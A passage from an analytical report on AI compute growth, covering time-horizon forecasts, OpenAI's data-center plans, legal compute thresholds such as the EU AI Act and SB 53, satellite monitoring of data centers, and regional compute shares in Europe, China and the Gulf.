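The next step is to find the growth of A. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast, the denominator outpaces the numerator and growth slows. If A grows too slowly, its growth speeds up. It settles where the two parts grow equally fast:

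> growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that compute is growing so quickly that half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months. They then assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total R&D compute. Both therefore grow at the same rate as the total, and

> growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been roughly constant. That makes F a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

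In the model, an overcount also means that a capability milestone arrives later than forecast. A developer with less compute than expected has less for experiments, so its algorithms fall behind too. In the long run, the delay is ln k ÷ ln g, the same as for compute. At 4x growth, the portfolio's overcount would delay the milestone by 10 months.

If algorithms improve at their own pace regardless of compute, the delay is shorter. With algorithms multiplying effective compute by a each year, it is

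> delay (years) = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln a)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year. At that rate, the delay would fall from 10 months to 5. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2x to 37x.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, within a family of AI models trained with the same algorithms, a plot of time horizon against training compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both of which come in several sizes. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks.

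The regression used one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for these levels (R² = 0.906).

The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the largest one with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. This raised the R² to 0.949.

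The estimate of γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. Two Epoch AI contributors earlier estimated λ ÷ β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, which makes γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) about 0.9. This is close to the historical trend, since OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which implies a value near 1.

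The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, and they note that other theories could also predict a constant γ.

### The forecast from OpenAI's own plan

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast through 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing as fast as in 2029–2030. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

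AI models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach it at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

The forecast used OpenAI's planned spending without discounting it. The delays come entirely from a slowdown already in the company's plan, so unfinished data centers or rising chip prices would add to them. OpenAI's spending plans have since grown, which could shorten the delays if the extra money keeps compute growing quickly for longer.

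More distant milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown. If growth falls from r₁ to r₂ at time T, a milestone originally due at a later time t is late by

> delay (years) = (t − T) × (r₁ ÷ r₂ − 1)

If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. AI models reach any given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so the 80% forecast slips more. If a construction shortfall brought the slowdown forward by a year, each of these milestones would be delayed by another year.

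Whitfill and colleagues also considered the case where returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In that case, the delay in reaching a one-week, 50% time horizon rises from two years in their main forecast to seven.

When the model includes human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web app that converts any path of compute or spending into a time horizon forecast, so a forecaster can enter a discounted plan instead of OpenAI's own.

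### If OpenAI adds half of what it plans

Under its internal plan, OpenAI would grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 12 GW at the end of 2027, an increase of 10.1 GW. If it added only half of that, it would have about 7 GW, roughly what its reported spending plans could pay for.

OpenAI's computing power per watt grew about 1.35x a year in 2024 and 2025 because newer chips are more efficient. The example assumes that this growth continues, that R&D's share of compute stays the same, and that the time horizon would double every four months if OpenAI met its plan.

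| Illustrative result | Full plan | Half the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the end of 2027 (GW) | 12 | 7 |
| Annual growth in power | 2.5x | 1.9x |
| Annual growth in compute | 3.4x | 2.6x |
| Doubling time of the time horizon (months) | 4 | 5.2 |
| Increase in time horizon over two years | 64x | 25x |

Halving the additions reduces compute growth by only about 22% in logarithmic terms (ln 2.6 ÷ ln 3.4 ≈ 0.78), so the time horizon doubles about every five months instead of every four. However, the slower growth lasts two years, so the time horizon at the end of 2027 is about 40% as long as it would have been. If growth continues at the slower rate, OpenAI reaches the 64x increase in time horizon about seven months late.

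Even the full plan may be too slow to maintain a four-month doubling time. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. If the four-month pace depends on 4x growth, the doubling time would lengthen to about 4.5 months under the full plan and 5.8 months with half the additions.

AI 2027 also assumed that the leading developer's compute would grow 3.4x a year, which Dean calculated by multiplying 2.25x growth in the world's compute by 1.5x growth in the leader's share. OpenAI would therefore have to carry out its whole plan to match that growth.

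### Compute and the faster trend since 2024

The seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues started from is out of date. METR's newer measurements show a faster trend since 2024, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows 6x to 8x a year, compared with 3.3x before. If the model is correct and its parameters haven't changed, the logarithmic growth rate of R&D compute should have risen by about 55–75%.

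OpenAI's compute doesn't show an increase of that size. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by about the same factor in both years. R&D's share of compute spending fell from about three-quarters to about half, so R&D compute probably grew only about 3x in 2025.

Growth in the world's compute slowed over the same period. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

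Anthropic comes closer to the trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company's spending on compute has grown 4x a year, from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If each dollar bought about 30% more compute each year, Anthropic's total compute would have grown about 5x a year. But that total includes compute for serving users, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so R&D compute may have grown more slowly.

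Other changes could account for the rest of the acceleration:

- The reasoning methods that developers adopted in late 2024 made training much more efficient. The model assumes that algorithms improve smoothly, so it wouldn't predict a sudden gain like this.
- AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research. The model excludes this by assuming that experiments need only compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast would stop working if AI research began to accelerate itself without more compute, which they call a software-only singularity.
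- Counting peak operations may miss some of the growth in useful compute. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for compute capacity. Developers may therefore have been able to do more reinforcement learning than chip counts suggest.
- Some of the compute that companies added in 2023 may have affected AI models only a year or two later, since developers need time to install chips and train with them.

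A one-time gain from reasoning methods should eventually fade, and the doubling time would lengthen again. But if AI systems are speeding up research, the doubling time should keep getting shorter, even if compute growth stays the same.

They also change how much a shortfall in construction matters. A four-month doubling time means three doublings a year. Suppose compute growth explains only about 1.7 of those, which matches the old seven-month trend, and something unrelated to compute explains the other 1.3. Reducing compute growth by 22% would then lengthen the doubling time to only 4.6 months, instead of 5.2. The Whitfill model may therefore overstate the effect of a shortfall over the next few years, though its basic argument still applies if the other sources of progress run out.

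### How timeline forecasts use compute

Some older forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depended directly on how much compute would be available. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several that estimated the compute needed to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, then predicted when developers would have that much. One of them, the researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than expected, and updating the model's inputs moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

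The AI Futures Project starts from current AI capabilities instead. Its model predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Slower compute growth delays the predicted date, while AI systems that speed up research make it earlier.

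In most of the model's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress toward AGI. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of it limits how fast progress can be made, even after AI systems take over the coding. In some simulations, progress accelerates rapidly for a while and then depends on getting more chips.

The 2026 updates changed the predicted dates considerably without any new estimate of data center construction. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because of the faster time horizon trend and newly tested AI models. Kokotajlo also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three.

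In its next update, the AI Futures Project also estimated the date by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and by extrapolating coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2x and expected an Automated Coder at 20x. He assumed the amount above 1x doubles every five months, so it would rise from 1 to 19 in about 21 months.

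This simple calculation has no separate term for compute, so it assumes that compute and other inputs will keep supporting the same trend. The full model includes compute, but it used the same compute forecast for each method. The similar dates from all three methods are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a construction shortfall.

That forecast dated from December 2025. Brendan Halstead, another of the developers, said he had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. Updating the input might therefore increase projected compute, even after a discount for unfinished projects.

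A forecaster who discounts compute in this model should check what it already assumes. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that compute growth in its model slows in later years. Reducing growth again because of power or chip shortages could count the same slowdown twice. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow it. A long pause in data center permits would presumably make the dates later than forecast.

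The uncertainty about construction is small compared with some of the AI Futures model's other uncertainties. The model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing the one that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By contrast, the portfolio's entire 3.2x overcount moves a compute milestone by less than two years, even at 2x annual growth.

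A forecaster looking two or three years ahead may learn more from new capability measurements than from refining construction estimates. Construction matters more for distant milestones, because a lasting slowdown in compute growth has more time to compound.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer and their returns are uncertain. Investors could pay for a much larger data center immediately, but they are more likely to build a somewhat larger one, see how much its AI models earn, and then decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer as the projects grow. If a company increases its compute tenfold in each round, its compute grows 3.2x a year with two-year rounds and 2.2x a year with three-year rounds.

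Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that making each GPT generation 100 times larger every two years would require an unrealistic tenfold increase in capacity each year. He thought a new generation every three years might be feasible, but said that even this would require an ambitious fivefold increase each year. At 3x annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes a little over four years, and at 2x it takes more than six and a half.

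Growth could also slow when the leading developers run out of other users' chips to take over. If growth fell from 4x to 2.5x a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six months under the Whitfill model.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. OpenAI's spending on compute is still tripling each year.

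Even with flat spending, the world's stock of chips would keep growing. If the stock had tripled in the past year, adding the same amount each year would increase it by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, before counting any improvement in chips. Epoch AI notes that developers can also do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

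## What a miscount does to rules that rest on compute

Governments rely on estimates of compute too. Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain number of operations, oversight may depend on knowing where the largest clusters are, and export policy depends on how much compute each country has or will soon get. An overcount that moves a capability forecast by a year may not change who falls under a law, but it can badly distort estimates of a country's share of world compute.

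### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and other later training. Developers above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

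Whether either law applies depends on the compute that goes into a model, which the developer knows from its own records. A bad forecast can't bring a developer under either law, but it can lead legislators to set a compute threshold at the wrong level or regulators to hire too few staff.

The table converts each threshold into hardware, assuming a 90-day run at 40% of peak 8-bit performance.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100e needed | IT power with B200s (MW) | IT power with Rubin (MW) |
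|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 13 | 6 |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 130 | 58 |
| 10^28 | 1.6 million | 1,300 | 580 |

The illustrative portfolio's training run is far above both legal thresholds, with or without the discounts. With B200s, it uses 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP after the discounts and 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP without them, or 36 and 110 times California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The owner would reach that threshold with only 3% of the capacity expected by the end of 2028.

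The discount would matter for a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, because only a run based on the full 10 GW would cross it, whether the buildings hold B200s or the more realistic mix of B200s and Rubin. If legislators chose that threshold because they expected, based on announced capacity, that every leading developer would soon pass it, the law might at first apply to nobody. But with the mix of chips, the discounted run would already use 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer could cross the threshold by training for 132 days instead of 90, or by using 30% of its chips instead of 20%.

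### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They project the compute available for all AI work, assign part of it to training released models, and divide that part among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%.

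The main input is growth in compute of 4.1x a year. This average gives a quarter of the weight to the 6.3x growth seen in 2017–2023 and three-quarters to a 3.4x rate from Dean's forecast for AI 2027. Dean's 3.4x describes only the leading developer, but Kumar and Manning apply it to AI work as a whole, for which Dean's own figure was 2.25x. The 3.4x rate has been closer so far, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022.

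None of this comes from announced data centers, but a forecaster who overcounted them would also overestimate compute growth. Kumar and Manning tested different weights for the two rates, which shows how much such an error would matter.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models by end of 2028, median (90% interval) | Median at 3.7x growth | Median at 4.85x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 (103–306) | 150 | 195 |
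| 10^26 | 81 (45–148) | 64 | 101 |
| 10^27 | 27 (9–56) | 15 | 41 |
| 10^28 | 3 (0–8) | 0 | 8 |

Compounded from 2023 to 2028, the faster rate gives almost four times as much compute as the slower one, a somewhat larger gap than the portfolio's 3.2x overcount. Yet it adds only 30% to the number of models above the EU's threshold and 58% to the number above California's, because the largest models in 2028 far exceed both thresholds at either growth rate. The faster rate multiplies the number of models above 10^27 FLOP by 2.7.

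The number of developers who train large models matters at least as much. If the year's largest model uses only 5% of all training compute, enough remains to train many others of similar size. In Kumar and Manning's worked example, each tenfold size band then holds about 56 models, compared with about 5 if the largest model uses half the compute. They draw this share from a range of 5% to 50% in their forecast.

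They also assume that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. These shares are several times the 7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that Denain and Wu traced to final training runs. A test with shares of 70–90% raises the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP from 165 to 221. However, the paper gives exactly the same results for a test of a different assumption, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

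The forecast fits the past well. It gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24, and its 90% intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023. But the match with the 2020 to 2023 counts is weak evidence, because Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build the forecast. The count also doesn't equal the number of models a regulator will have to deal with. For example, some developers will release models only in China, and companies that modify someone else's model may themselves be subject to the rules.

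Regulators could instead set a threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14–16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with almost no change from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises as models grow. But the regulator then has to know how much compute the largest run used. Suppose it estimated 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP from announced capacity when the developer had used 3.6 × 10^27. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would be 1.1 × 10^27 instead of 3.6 × 10^26, and the rules would not cover models between the two.

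### Smaller developers

For a developer close to a threshold, construction delays can decide whether a model crosses it. A startup that rented an entire 25 MW data center full of B200s for one 90-day run, for example, would have about 23,000 H100e, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If only half of the building opened on time, as happened to Nebius in New Jersey, the run would use 7 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below California's threshold. With Rubin chips, half of the building would be enough to cross it.

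Many companies could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. It needs about 35 million H100e-hours, which would cost $42–53 million at the prices Epoch AI estimates Meta paid in late 2025, or about $160 million at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. SB 53's extra duties apply only to companies with high revenue, but the EU's threshold has no revenue test.

The forecast is also least certain for small models. Kumar and Manning use a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so they treat their medians as closer to a lower bound. When they assign much more of the compute to smaller models to allow for this, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 165 to 359, while the median above 10^27 hardly changes. A regulator planning for the EU's 10^25 threshold should therefore worry more about missing small developers than about overcounting gigawatt campuses.

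### What governments can monitor

If oversight depends on knowing where large clusters are, missing a real site is worse than listing one that doesn't exist. An official can check an announced campus with a satellite image and cross it off the list if the land is empty. But nobody checks a site that isn't on the list, and discounting the national total doesn't help find it.

Public tracking has improved quickly. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the 13 US sites it covered held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44% at 86 sites. By late 2026, it had grown to 99 sites but still covered only 46%, partly because the world's stock of chips was growing too.

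The remaining gap matters for the legal thresholds because a 10^26 FLOP run needs only about 13 MW of B200s, and Epoch AI is most likely to miss sites below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists limits its guide to satellite monitoring to data centers of at least 50–100 MW, since smaller ones can be inside ordinary commercial buildings. Regulators therefore can't rely on satellite images to enforce California's threshold. The images would be much more useful for enforcing a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, because a run that size would need more than 500 MW even with Rubin chips.

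Overhead images are best for checking progress at sites officials already know about. In October 2024, the developer Khazna said its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists found that construction was too far behind to meet that date, and by April 2025 Khazna had moved the first phase to December 2026. Images can also show whether a company is complying with its permits. After residents complained about unpermitted gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, the company began removing them. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, within the limit of 15.

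Images are less useful once a site is operating, because little changes on the outside. Thermal images could help. The imagery company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks is probably sharp enough to pick out hot equipment at a data center. But heat doesn't identify the chips or the company using them, and a regulator of AI models needs to know both.

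Governments need records from the companies themselves to do that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce its existing export policies, the United States needs a "know your customer" scheme that would require sellers to establish who is buying or using the compute. Governments can also demand information that outsiders can't get, as Texas did in its 2026 audit.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends using satellite images alongside such records, especially for China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where less information is public. It also suggests using the images to help verify future international agreements on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a satellite imagery team for nuclear safeguards.

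### Europe's share of world compute

Europe 2031 forecasts how the world's AI compute will be divided among regions. It projects that Europe will have about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW of the world's 373 GW by 2031. Europe's share would rise from roughly 5% today to 8% in 2028, then fall to 5.6% in 2031. China would have about 15% that year, the United States a little under 70%, and all other countries about 11%.

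The European figure comes from a database of existing and announced AI data centers of 10 MW or more, and Europe 2031 assumes that developers will build most of the announced ones. The world total comes mainly from chip supply. This makes Europe's share very sensitive to the completion rate, because a discount lowers Europe's capacity without lowering the total. If both figures came from announcements and every region had the same completion rate, the discount would cancel out:

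> Europe's share = (c × Europe's announced capacity) ÷ (c × world announced capacity)

Europe 2031 has a good reason to hold the total fixed. Chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum, so chips that can't go into an unfinished building in Europe will probably go elsewhere.

The next table treats the 2 GW due by the end of 2026 as certain and applies two of the completion rates from US and industry forecasts to the other 19 GW.

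| Assumption | Europe in 2031 (GW) | Share of 373 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031's forecast | 21 | 5.6% |
| McDonald's completion rate (71%) | 15.5 | 4.2% |
| Uptime Intelligence's completion rate (50%) | 11.5 | 3.1% |

These shares may be too low. Europe 2031 doesn't say how much it has already discounted, so the table could count some failures twice. Companies will also announce more European projects before 2031, and Europe 2031 expects such missing sites to offset part of the overcount. At a completion rate of 50%, they would have to add 9.5 GW to offset all of it, which is possible over five years but not certain.

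France accounts for 37% of the forecast for Europe, or nearly 8 GW. If only half of that capacity opened and everything else went to plan, Europe's share would fall to 4.6%. The 8% peak in 2028 is even less secure, because projects that open a year or two late would still count toward 2031 but not toward 2028.

The discount also changes how hard it would be to meet a target. Europe 2031 describes a more ambitious scenario in which Europe aims for 15% of world compute in 2031, or about 56 GW. Existing plans total 21 GW, so governments and companies would need to add 35 GW, or 44 GW if only 11.5 GW of those plans is built.

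Elsewhere, Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale announcements that add up to almost 24 GW:

| Country | Listed announcements (GW) |
|---|---|
| UAE | 5.0 |
| India | 5.0 |
| South Korea | 4.0 |
| Canada | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 2.5 |

Europe 2031 calls it very likely that these countries and others outside the United States and China will together have more compute than Europe, even if their largest projects are riskier. But if half of the listed capacity opens and Europe gets its full 21 GW, the other countries would stay ahead only if smaller, unlisted projects in places such as Malaysia, Japan and Australia supplied more than 9 GW.

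### China's share in gigawatts and in chips

Europe 2031 puts China's current share of world compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. Chinese chips perform fewer operations per watt, so the same power supports less compute. The two shares imply that a gigawatt in China holds about 40% as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere:

> (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (11.5 ÷ 88.5) ≈ 0.40

Individual sites show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,160 at Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of the power listed for Colossus 2 but only 7% of its compute.

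The gap between Huawei and Nvidia in compute per megawatt may widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have about 400 H100e per megawatt in early 2028, while its projection for a UAE data center with Nvidia chips works out to about 2,000. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3x in 2026 to 9x in 2028. That also suggests Huawei will fall further behind, although it isn't a measure of compute per watt.

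If so, China's share of world power could rise while its share of compute falls. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have 15% of world power in 2031. At today's ratio of 0.4, that would be about 6.6% of compute. If the ratio fell to 0.2, it would be about 3.4%, less than China's share now.

Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because its readers need to plan power grids, and because Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so the choice of unit makes little difference when comparing them. An official who wants to know whether export controls are limiting China's compute should count in H100e.

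### Announced capacity in the Gulf

The UAE's 5 GW is a single project, the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries announced during President Trump's visit in 2025. It was part of a wider deal in which the UAE got access to Nvidia chips in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

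In November 2025, before any of the campus was operating, the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the UAE. According to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived.

A year after that decision, there was still no public confirmation that any of the 5 GW was running. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI with 200 MW due in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed it as under construction on November 23. Khazna, the builder, said in August that it had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and would hand over capacity by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026)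 reported in October that everything beyond the 1 GW cluster existed only as plans.

Announcements about the "first phase" are easy to misread because sources use the term for different amounts of capacity. The National uses it for the whole 1 GW, while officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised a first phase of 500 MW by the end of the year, more than twice the 200 MW in other reports. For comparison, all the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of roughly 340 MW.

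War has since put the single-campus plan in doubt. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's military named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that the UAE would probably replace the campus with a network of sites across the country, and was considering putting some underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Smaller and underground sites would be harder to monitor by satellite, and each would need its own grid connection and cooling.

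The supply of chips may limit Stargate UAE more than construction does. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch projects that the site will have 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2028. One year of buying Blackwell chips at that rate and two years of buying Rubin chips would supply almost exactly that much computing power. If the project's other 4 GW is facility power, it would need about another million Rubin chips, which would take ten years to acquire at the same rate.
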